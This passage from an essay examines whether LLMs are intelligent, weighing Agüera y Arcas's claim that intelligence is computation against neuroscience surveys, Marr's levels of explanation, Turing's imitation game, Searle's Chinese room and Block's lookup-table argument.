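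An opposite bias, just as easy to overlook, comes from which tests researchers choose to write. Written questions with short answers cost little to produce and mark, while a test that lasts for months or needs a robot is expensive, so researchers write many of the first kind and few of the second. Models could therefore pass nearly every existing test and still fail at a large part of what people do. Agüera y Arcas's claim that we are running out of tests partly reflects what researchers have found convenient to test, as well as what models can do.

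Tasks chosen without regard to whether machines fail at them would make a better sample. Hendrycks and colleagues came close to this by starting from psychologists' catalogue of human abilities, and Ying and colleagues by using games that were popular with players. Both found that the models of 2025 fell far short of people, a result that would be hard to attribute to designers looking for weaknesses.

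## Do most computational neuroscientists hold that intelligence is computation?

Agüera y Arcas's argument relies on tests and on the premise that intelligence is computation, which he says most computational neuroscientists accept. There appears to be no published survey of their views on this. The nearest surveys suggest that neuroscientists in general are divided over how useful it is to think of the brain as a computer. Only about a third agree that a human being is a set of functions that different materials could carry out.

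### Three claims about brains and computers

People who say that the mind is a computer may mean any of three things:

1. A computer can simulate the brain.
2. The brain itself computes.
3. Intelligence is nothing more than the right computation, in any material.

Being able to simulate a system doesn't show that the system computes. Astronomers simulate the solar system, but the planets don't compute their orbits. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette has made the same point about brains.

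Something that computes can also depend on things other than computation. A modern car calculates how much fuel to inject, but it also needs the fuel. Similarly, even if the brain computes, intelligence might also depend on something else, such as the chemistry of living cells or a body to look after.

The intelligence-test argument depends on the strongest claim, that the right computation is enough for intelligence in any material, because an LLM has no neurons, hormones or metabolism. Even if we knew that brains compute, we still wouldn't know whether a data centre could be intelligent.

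A computational neuroscientist can spend a career without accepting that intelligence is computation. Someone who simulates how an epileptic seizure spreads only needs to believe that a computer can imitate brain tissue. Someone who studies how the brain locates a sound also assumes that the brain computes. Neither has to decide what would follow if the same computation ran on chips. *Computational theory of mind*, a philosophical introduction, recommends speaking of "theories" in the plural, because researchers understand the idea in substantially different ways and share a family of research programmes more than a single thesis.

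### From on-off neurons to levels of explanation

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* credits Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, rather than Turing, with turning this mathematics into a model of the mind in 1943. They started from the discovery that a neuron fires fully or not at all, which makes it resemble a switch.

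Their simplified neuron fires when the number of active inputs reaches its threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both are active, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it fires when either is active, which is OR. An inhibitory input supplies NOT. Engineers can build any digital circuit from these three operations, so a large enough network of such neurons could do whatever the circuit does.

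The rate and timing of a neuron's firing matter, and chemicals in the surrounding tissue alter how it responds. Few neuroscientists now think of a neuron as a simple switch, but many still think a network of neurons transforms signals according to a rule.

The vision researcher David Marr gave the field its standard way of describing such rules. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. For example, one can explain how we hear where a sound comes from at each of these levels.

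- **The computational level** concerns what the system works out and why. A sound from the right reaches the right ear first. If the ears are a distance d apart, the sound comes from an angle θ to one side of straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound, the delay is roughly Δt = (d × sin θ) / c. For ears 20 centimetres apart and a sound 30 degrees to the right, it is about 0.3 milliseconds. The task is to get from the delay to the angle.
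- **The algorithmic level** concerns the method. One method is to hold back the signal from the nearer ear by various amounts and see which amount makes the two signals coincide.
- **The implementational level** concerns the physical parts. In barn owls, nerve fibres of different lengths supply the delays, and each of the neurons they lead to fires most when the signals from both ears arrive together. The most active neurons therefore indicate the direction.

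Mammals perform the same task, but experiments on gerbils and guinea pigs suggest they use a different method, comparing the overall activity of two large groups of neurons. A device with two microphones can also do the task in software. So different materials can carry out the same computation, which supports Agüera y Arcas's view.

The example also shows that describing a task reveals little about the method used to do it. Brains and LLMs may both predict, but that claim is at Marr's computational level and leaves open whether they predict in similar ways. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that neuroscientists often overlook this when they use the theory that the brain weighs evidence by the rules of probability. The paper accepts that the theory usefully describes many tasks, but objects when researchers treat the description as an explanation of how the brain performs them.

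Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski wrote the field's best-known general statement, *The Computational Brain*, in 1992. On their broad definition, a physical system computes if we can interpret its states as representing something else and explain its changes as operations on those representations. They had no doubt that brains compute in this sense. But they criticised the idea that researchers could work out the brain's algorithms without studying its tissue, because the tissue limits which algorithms are possible. For example, neurons take several milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a familiar object in about half a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row and must do a great deal in parallel.

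These texts all treat the brain as something that computes, but a scientist can use them without deciding whether a machine that carried out the same computation would be intelligent.

### Intelligence as prediction

Agüera y Arcas goes further than these texts. He holds that brains are literally computers, a point he repeated to Big Think. According to the Harvard Gazette, he also thinks that most of the brain's computation is prediction. This fits his broad definition of intelligence as whatever a system does to predict and influence its surroundings.

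In his conversation with Poggio Lab, he summarised the theory as P(future | past), the probability of each possible future given what has happened so far. He traced the idea back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, and mentioned the neuroscientist Karl Friston as a modern advocate. The formula for an LLM's next token has the same form. If brains are machines for predicting the future, this similarity might suggest that LLMs do the same thing with text.

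Neuroscientists have good evidence that parts of the brain predict. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning. The neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. After a light had come on before the juice many times, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fell below their usual rate of firing. A simple formula fits the responses at the moment when juice is due:

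prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If the juice is worth 1, the error is 1 − 0 = 1 when the monkey gets juice it didn't expect, 1 − 1 = 0 when it gets juice it expected, and 0 − 1 = −1 when it expects juice and gets none. Computer scientists had already used such errors to train machines, so the match was an impressive success for the computational approach.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a similar account of vision in 1999. In their model, higher areas of the visual cortex send predictions down to lower areas, which send back only the part of the signal that the predictions missed. This could explain why some neurons respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one. When a line is long, higher areas can use the rest of it to predict the part that the neuron responds to, so the neuron has little error to send back.

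But evidence that the brain predicts is not evidence that intelligence is only prediction. A weather service predicts the weather well without influencing it. Agüera y Arcas recognises this, and told Poggio Lab that the point of having a brain is to compare the futures that would follow from different actions and pick the better one. That requires predicting the future from both the past and a possible action, P(future | past, action), and some way of deciding which future is better. In its first stage of training, an LLM only predicts text that people wrote. It doesn't choose between actions, and no outcome is better or worse for it. Later training rewards some replies over others, and agents built on LLMs act and receive feedback on the results, so these systems are more comparable to brains than a model that has only learned to continue text.

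He also argues that all life computes, using an argument from the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s von Neumann concluded that to build a copy of itself, a machine would need a tape of instructions, a part that builds whatever the tape describes, and a part that copies the tape. If the tape describes both parts, the machine can reproduce. Living cells turned out to work like this, with DNA as the tape, ribosomes as builders and an enzyme called DNA polymerase as the copier. Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that something therefore has to be a computer to replicate.

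Even if he is right, the argument gives the premise little support. By its logic, a growing bacterium is a computer, so everything alive computes, and computation can't explain why some living things are far more intelligent than others. According to *Cognition Without Neural Representation*, von Neumann himself always resisted the brain-computer metaphor because biological systems and computers are so different.

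### What neuroscientists told surveys

In April and May 2025, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues invited 280,225 people who had published in neuroscience journals to answer questions about the mind and brain. They analysed responses from up to 2,657 of them in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (2026). Respondents gave computational theory an average rating of 5.39 as a framework for understanding the brain, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 10 (good).

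Navarro-Peña and colleagues interpret this as a degree of indifference, but it looks more like disagreement among respondents, since the standard deviation was 2.57, so ratings of 3 and 8 were not unusual. They also sorted respondents into six groups by their overall pattern of answers. The largest group, with 19 per cent of the sample, stood out for opposing the computational approach. Respondents also answered questions about whether they agreed with particular statements.

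| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| All mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain | 64% |
| The computational theory of the brain is useful for my research | 44% |
| A person is a set of functions that other materials could also carry out | 35% |
| Neuroscience will make it possible to transfer a person's mental activity to a synthetic device | 22% |

About a third accepted the statement about functions, which comes closest to the claim that the material doesn't matter. That statement is stronger than Agüera y Arcas needs, because it concerns the whole human being. Someone could think that intelligence is computation but that love, pain or having a body is not, so more people might have accepted a statement about intelligence alone.

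The main results give no separate percentages for computational neuroscientists, but Navarro-Peña and colleagues compared research areas on sets of questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. The two questions about computation formed their own set, on which computational neuroscientists were more favourable than the comparison group. The statement about functions belonged to a different set, along with questions about whether the brain is deterministic and whether people lack free will. Research areas did not differ significantly on that set.

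This suggests that computational neuroscientists are more likely than their colleagues to think that the brain computes, but not noticeably more likely to think that its material is irrelevant. The evidence is weak, because the statement about functions contributed only modestly to its set of questions, and the others in that set were about something else. It is still the only published evidence that separates the two beliefs within the field Agüera y Arcas cites.

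Support for the computational approach also fell almost steadily with respondents' age. Similarly, junior researchers were more willing to call LLMs intelligent in the survey by Højer and colleagues. Only 1.39 per cent of the neuroscientists who received invitations responded to the survey by Navarro-Peña and colleagues, and those interested in philosophy may have been more likely to respond. That survey also had no questions about AI.

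In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed a more relevant group. Of their 312 respondents, 279 had an abstract in the programme of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, between 2022 and 2024, and the other 33 were experts on the physical traces of memory. The survey asked about whole brain emulation, copying a brain's structure into a computer in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that this could in theory work from a preserved brain.

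That is lower than one might expect from people who supposedly think the mind is computation, but it is hard to interpret. A respondent could be sure that brains compute and still doubt that a preserved brain keeps enough information. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what would be needed to read a memory besides a snapshot of the brain's structure, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing brain activity. Estimates of the chance of recovering any long-term memory from a preserved brain were also split, clustering around 75 and 10 per cent, with a median of 41 per cent.

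The respondents also thought emulation was a long way off, with median dates of about 2045 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 2065 for mice and 2125 for people. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. So even the claim that a computer can simulate a whole brain in full detail is still only about what is possible in principle.

Some evidence seems more favourable to the premise. Favela and Machery reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) that a very large majority of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers they asked said that cognition involves representations, meaning states in the brain that stand for things. Many accounts of the mind define computation as operations on representations.

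Favela and Machery's experiments give a reason to put less weight on researchers' agreement that the brain is a computer. They described a study in which part of the brain responded to faces, and asked participants whether its activity represented the faces. The 177 neuroscientists who took part were willing to say that the area "responded to" or "processed" the faces, but on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represented" them. When the area responded to a house by mistake, they were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house. Favela and Machery suspect that the concept of representation is imprecise. Researchers might likewise endorse "the brain is a computer" as a familiar slogan without having worked out its consequences.

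Representation is also distinct from computation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, it is consistent to hold that cognition requires computation but not representation. Favela and Machery's questionnaire included questions about computation, but their published results cover only the question about representation.

No survey therefore supports the word "most". Agüera y Arcas's impression still deserves some weight, since he trained in the field and has given a keynote at COSYNE. If he means only that most computational neuroscientists think the brain computes, he is probably right, because the field's methods more or less assume it. But in an essay for the Long Now Foundation the same year, Agüera y Arcas (2025) called the "functional and computational view of the mind" itself "far from universal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's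 *The Computational Theory of Mind* likewise says that the theory was orthodox for many years but has more recently come under pressure from rivals.

### Does the brain compute at all?

In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini divides the objections into two types. Some critics say that neural processes have a feature that computations can't have, so the brain does not compute. Others say that computation is not enough to produce some mental ability, even if the brain does compute.

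Brette, a critic of the first type, is himself a theoretical neuroscientist who has built models of how animals locate sounds. In a 2019 article, he criticised the habit of saying that neurons "encode" things, such as the direction of a sound. Suppose an experimenter plays sounds from different directions and finds that a neuron fires 20 times a second when the sound is 30 degrees to the right. The same neuron may also fire more when the sound is louder, so 20 spikes a second could mean a quiet sound from one place or a loud sound from another. The experimenter can work out the direction from the firing rate only because they kept the volume fixed and knew where the loudspeaker was, but the brain has to locate sounds without those advantages.

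The usual reply is that the brain relies on many neurons, which respond to direction and loudness in different proportions. Together they can separate the two, much as two equations can determine two unknowns. This defends the idea that brains carry usable information about direction, but it doesn't fully answer Brette. He also thinks that talk of codes makes neural activity sound like a message to be read, when it actually causes things to happen in the body. A computational neuroscientist can accept that warning and still study what the network as a whole computes.

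Matthew Cobb, a British biologist who wrote a history of ideas about the brain, argues that scientists have always compared the brain to the most impressive machinery of their time, from hydraulic devices to telephone exchanges. He suspects that the comparison to computers will be replaced too. In a 2020 essay quoted in Mind Matters' *The Mind Is the Opposite of a Computer* (2020), he wrote of "a growing conviction among some neuroscientists" that the way forward is unclear. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* makes the same historical argument and adds that a developed non-computational approach to the mind already exists.

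The failure of old comparisons is some reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the newest one is wrong. People compared the heart to various other things before they correctly compared it to a pump. A stronger reason for doubt is that neuroscientists may not yet be able to tell which computations a system performs. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried common neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, the kind of chip that ran early video games. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, some were essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for other games. A brain researcher might have concluded that these transistors were specialized for *Donkey Kong*, but they did only simple operations that this game happened to need. The methods failed to reveal how the chip worked, even though it was certainly a computer.

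That experiment is compatible with the view that brains compute. But it is a problem for the claim that an LLM performs the right computation, because nobody knows enough about the brain's computations to compare them in detail with an LLM's.

Some critics offer a full alternative to computation. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that cognition might be less like a computer and more like the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. A computer could regulate an engine by measuring its speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. Watt's governor has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the valve, which slows the engine down. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, with no separate steps and no calculation.

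The governor is a good model for keeping one's balance but a weaker one for planning next month's holiday, because a future holiday can't physically affect the brain, so the brain needs some internal stand-in for it. Some people who work with brain data are still dissatisfied with the computational approach. The experimental neuroscientist Battaglia, in *Why the brain is not a computer*, writes that decades of experimental work made him increasingly uneasy with the mainstream view, because many observations are very hard to reconcile with it. The Transmitter's *Marco Facchin explores the ever-shifting landscape of neuroscience theory and philosophy* describes a recent workshop on the alternatives, called Beyond Neuro-computationalism.

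### What counts as a computer

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on brains and AI, argued in 2022 that much of this disagreement is about what "computer" means. Outside computer science, the word usually means a manufactured device that turns inputs into outputs one step after another. Brains are not like that. Computer scientists use the word more broadly, for any physical system that could in theory compute every function for which a step-by-step method exists, including systems made of DNA or quantum particles. They don't call a thrown ball a computer, because all it can do is trace a parabola.

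Richards and Lillicrap say a brain is literally a computer by the computer scientists' standard, because a person with a pencil and enough paper, time and patience could follow any program a laptop can run. Artificial neural networks can also in theory compute any function that such a program can, and real networks of neurons can presumably do at least as much.

They are right that many critics and defenders are talking past each other. But their definition can't support the rest of Agüera y Arcas's argument. Apart from limits on memory and time, a home computer from 1982 could also compute anything that has a step-by-step method, and nobody thinks it was intelligent. The same problem applies to the claim that LLMs gain this universal ability when they reason step by step, which Poggio Lab attributes to Agüera y Arcas's book. It means that no computable task is beyond LLMs in principle, but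 not that they can do any particular task.

The pencil-and-paper argument also shows what a person can do deliberately, not how neurons work when the person recognises a face. Piccinini's more demanding account does concern how a system works. On his view, a physical system computes if it has the function of transforming some quantity according to a rule that is independent of the medium. Such a rule refers only to differences within the quantity, such as high and low, and not to what the quantity is made of, so an adding machine can use voltages, gears or beads.

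A function can be performed in several ways and still depend on its medium. People can make mousetraps out of wood, wire or glue, but every mousetrap has to deal with actual mice, so trapping mice is not a computation. Agüera y Arcas's Long Now essay gives the example of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Cells can make it with or without oxygen, and the rest of the body can use it either way. By Piccinini's standard, making ATP is like trapping mice, because both routes must produce real ATP. The example shows that living things can perform one function by different means, but not that the function is a computation.

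Piccinini thinks that brains pass his test, because what matters to the next neuron is mainly the rate and timing of the signals it gets. He thinks brains are neither digital, as McCulloch and Pitts supposed, nor simply analogue. His main evidence is the success of computational explanations. In *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, he argues that if successful explanation is the measure of what is real, then cognition involves neural computation. The dopamine experiments and the research on the barn owl's hearing are successes of this kind, and no rival approach has matched them yet. They make it reasonable to believe that the brain computes, but they don't test whether computation is all there is to intelligence.

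### Accepting the computing brain and doubting the rest

Several prominent critics of machine minds accept much of the computational approach. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, is one of the best-known supporters of the theory that perception is prediction. He also defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He argues that a brain, unlike a computer, can't be divided into a program and the machine that runs it. Neurons have to keep themselves alive while they signal, and their activity continually changes their structure. In his view, the brain's most basic predictions regulate the body, for example by keeping its temperature and blood sugar within safe limits.

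If Seth is right, prediction does not necessarily have the same results in other systems as it does in the brain. But his argument is about consciousness, which he separates from intelligence, so he could call an LLM intelligent without contradicting himself. His argument counts against Agüera y Arcas's premise only for people who think intelligence requires consciousness, and only 35 per cent of the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues considered consciousness relevant.

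Gary Marcus argued in The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* that even the brain systems behind emotion take in signals and transform them, as computers do. Yet he denies that LLMs have general intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch similarly thinks that brains compute but that nobody has yet discovered what gives people their universal ability to reason, according to the Long Now essay.

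The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher has suggested one way LLMs might perform only some of the right computations. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that she compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife, with separate tools for language, perception, navigation and judging other people. In this comparison, an LLM is one excellent tool, the corkscrew. The comparison fits text-only models better than the models of 2026, although GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with tangled lines suggests that some tools may still be missing.

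Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues raise a more technical objection. They accept that cognition may be computation, but deny that engineers can therefore build a human-like mind by training a system on human behaviour. In a 2024 paper, they imagine an engineer who has a perfect supply of data and may use any learning method. She has to produce a program that behaves as people would, but it need only do slightly better than chance. They offer a proof that no method can guarantee this in a feasible time, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible situations. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

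The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy has replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. A guarantee has to cover every possible pattern of behaviour, including those with almost no regularity to learn, but real people behave in fairly regular ways. Such results are also a poor guide to practice. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that finding settings to fit a set of examples can be intractable even for a network of three artificial neurons, yet developers now train networks with billions of parameters.

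The proof would not refute Agüera y Arcas even if it were sound, because he doesn't claim that LLMs reproduce human behaviour. His argument requires only that their computation be good and broad enough to count as intelligence, and neuroscience has no agreed standard for that.

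## Is a working simulation of intelligence itself intelligent?

Agüera y Arcas claims that LLMs pass nearly every test people pass and that intelligence is computation. Even if both claims are true, it doesn't follow that LLMs are intelligent. If intelligence is computation, a system is intelligent when it carries out the right computation, whatever it is made of. But the tests show only that an LLM's answers are as good as people's. Different computations can give the same answers, so an LLM could pass every test without carrying out the right one.

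Two programs can add whole numbers below 100 in different ways. One adds the units, carries if necessary and then adds the tens, as children learn at school. The other stores all 10,000 possible sums and looks up the one it needs. Nobody can tell the programs apart by their answers on a test that uses only numbers below 100. If someone asks for 412 + 365, however, the first program only has to repeat its steps for the hundreds, while the second has no stored answer.

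Agüera y Arcas says that a working simulation of intelligence is intelligence, just as a simulated addition is an addition. A program can simulate a process by going through its steps or by only reproducing its results. His comparison works for a program that goes through the steps, but correct answers alone can't show that an LLM does this.

### Turing's case for judging by performance

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the classic reasons for judging a machine by its answers. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed asking instead whether a machine could do well in his imitation game, now known as the Turing test. The players type their answers, so appearance and voice don't affect the result, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the questioner asks for a sonnet about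 the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764.

The player in his example takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong, answering 105,621 when the total is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine in the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The game therefore rewards a machine for seeming human, even where that means doing worse. Turing also accepts that a machine might think so differently from people that it would lose. He calls this a very strong objection, but sees no need to worry about it if a machine wins. So he treats winning as good evidence of thinking without treating losing as evidence against it.

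Turing's main argument was a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of applying this strict standard to each other, people follow what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

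He then compared the game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learned it by rote. He imagined an examiner asking a poet questions about a sonnet that someone who had only memorised it would soon be unable to answer. The examiner asks why the first line has "a summer's day" when "a spring day" might do as well, and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

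This argument is better than the appeal to politeness because it explains why some performances are stronger evidence than others. Turing knew that a machine could produce good lines by simple means, and gave the example of playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He relied on unexpected follow-up questions to expose this. His argument therefore supports tests that a machine couldn't have prepared for, but gives much less support to a fixed exam whose questions resemble the training data.

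It isn't clear that Turing thought passing his test would settle whether a machine is intelligent. In a 1952 radio broadcast, quoted in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013), he said that asking whether a machine could pass was "not the same" as asking whether machines think, but "near enough for our present purposes". Rapaport (2026) goes further in *Has AI Succeeded?*, taking Turing's lesson to be that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. Rapaport thinks LLMs may not be intelligent, though people already treat them as if they were. If Rapaport is right about Turing, Agüera y Arcas can't rely on Turing for his conclusion that LLMs *are* intelligent.

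### The Chinese room

Thirty years after Turing's paper, the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a machine could answer questions perfectly without understanding anything. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes.

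One of Searle's stories is about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Anyone who understands the story will infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this is never stated. If the story and the question were in Chinese, which Searle can't read, he could still answer correctly by following good enough rules, without knowing that the story was about a hamburger. He would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program. He concludes that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

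If he is right, the premise that intelligence is computation is false, at least for any intelligence that requires understanding. Better tests of LLMs wouldn't help, since even the right computation would not be enough for understanding.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. Its defenders accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

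In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) objects that this confuses a person with a process the person carries out. He calls the man Mr Hyde and the process Dr Jekyll, after the two characters who share a body in Stevenson's novel. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, if the process meets the other conditions for understanding. Searle rejects a similar idea. He says the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which.

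McCarthy is right that what is true of the man need not be true of the process, so the thought experiment doesn't prove that the process understands nothing. But the systems reply doesn't show that the process does understand, either. The strongest support for Searle's argument is the reader's sense that nothing in the room could possibly understand Chinese. That sense may be unreliable for anything as large as an LLM, because nobody has much basis for an intuition about what such a large process could or couldn't understand. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and performs about one multiplication and one addition with each of them for every token. At one operation a second, a man doing this by hand would need more than 25,000 years to produce one token.

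Supporters of the robot reply suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection to the world. Searle answers that this concedes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He also thinks the robot still wouldn't understand. If he sat inside it, some of the Chinese symbols would come from the camera and some of those he passed back would move the legs, but he wouldn't know either fact. This argument is open to the same objection as before, because he again infers what the whole robot lacks from what the man inside it lacks.

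Most philosophers agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 67 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards this view, and about 18 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that it does understand. But the survey came two years before ChatGPT, and its question was about understanding, not intelligence. Philosophers who think the room understands nothing could still disagree about whether an LLM is generally competent.

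### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also wrote that nobody supposes a simulation of a rainstorm "will leave us all drenched", or that a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone should then think that a simulation of understanding understands. People still often quote this remark against machine minds.

The usual reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated storm makes nobody wet because it contains no water. But a simulated calculation gives a real sum, and a simulated chess player makes real moves that can beat a real opponent. Likewise, if a program imitates a mathematician and writes a valid proof, other mathematicians can use the proof.

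Agüera y Arcas's artificial kidney does a kidney's work because it actually filters blood. A computer model of a kidney filters nothing, however accurate it is. The artificial kidney therefore shows that one material can replace another, but it doesn't show that a simulation can replace the real thing. To argue that, he has to rely on the comparison with addition and show that intelligence is more like adding than like filtering blood.

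The comparison with addition is fairly good for general intelligence. Intelligence mostly produces answers, plans, proofs and decisions, and these are just as real when a machine produces them. Even Searle allows that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way thoughts are about things, as a belief can be about rain. By accepting that a machine can calculate without it, Searle leaves room for machines to have many other capacities without it too. He could call these capacities competence rather than intelligence, but then part of his disagreement with Agüera y Arcas would be about which word to use.

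A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. Consciousness differs from reasoning because other people can check and use an answer, but not a feeling. A program that prints "that hurts" at the right moments has produced a real sentence, but whether it has produced any pain depends on what pain is. A simulation might produce real pain if pain is a computation, but not if pain depends on the chemistry of living tissue, just as simulating rain produces no water. So someone can accept that simulated reasoning is reasoning and still doubt that simulated pain is pain. Turing wrote that there is a mystery about consciousness, but that his question didn't depend on solving it.

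A simulation may also be less intelligent than the original because it runs too slowly. In a comment on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran points out that a universal computer can run any other machine's program, but generally much more slowly. If intelligence means acting well in one's circumstances, a copy that reproduced a mind faithfully but took a year to answer a simple question could be much less intelligent than the original. This matters little for LLMs, which usually answer faster than people do.

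### The look-up table

Functionalism is the philosophical view closest to Agüera y Arcas's. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. Pain, for example, would be whatever state injury normally causes and that in turn causes distress and a wish for it to stop. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest version of the theory, in which mental states are states of a Turing machine.

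Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which defines mental states by behaviour alone. A standard objection to behaviourism is that no mental state has a fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream will normally take one when offered, but not if they think it is axle grease or that they would have to return the favour. Their behaviour depends on their other beliefs and desires, so functionalists define each state partly by its relations to the others. A functionalist can therefore agree that the material doesn't matter and still say that good answers aren't enough for intelligence, because the states that lead to the answers must also be organised in the right way.

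Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that gives the right answers without the right internal organisation. A team of programmers lists every conversation with sensible replies that two people could type in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The programmers could model the replies on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could hold a sensible conversation about anything.

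His reason is that the programmers did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but the grandmasters choose all the moves, so once we know how he does it, we can't judge his intelligence from his play.

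Block's argument allows an intelligent machine to work differently from a person. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds used different methods from ours. He also thinks that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's rather than theirs, just as a child's intelligence isn't its parents'. He doesn't say exactly what the lookup table lacks, beyond a "richness" of processing that may have to do with such general methods.

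McDermott objects that nobody would have to write the replies in Block's table. Suppose scientists had an ordinary program that most people accepted as intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by computing results in advance and storing them, and doing this for every possible question would automatically turn the program into Block's table. The table would also have to store how long to wait before each reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott concludes that such a table might be as intelligent as the original program, but with a shorter lifespan.

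It seems more natural to say that the intelligence was at work while the program was filling in the table, and that nothing intelligent happens when a machine reads out an entry. Still, McDermott has shown that part of the force of Block's example comes from imagining that people wrote the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also challenges the example, but on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

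### A table too large to exist

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose a conversation is limited to 1,000 characters, or a long paragraph, and uses only 30 symbols, which is enough for the alphabet, a space and three punctuation marks. The number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings would be gibberish, but even without those, there would be far more strings than atoms. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations.

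Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible. His target is the claim that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible answers, and a single conceivable exception refutes a claim about what a word means. This reply is sound, but it works only against a definition. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that does well in the game thinks in the actual world, so a table that can't exist in the actual world is not a counterexample. McDermott also reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring a program to be of reasonable size as well as pass the test, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

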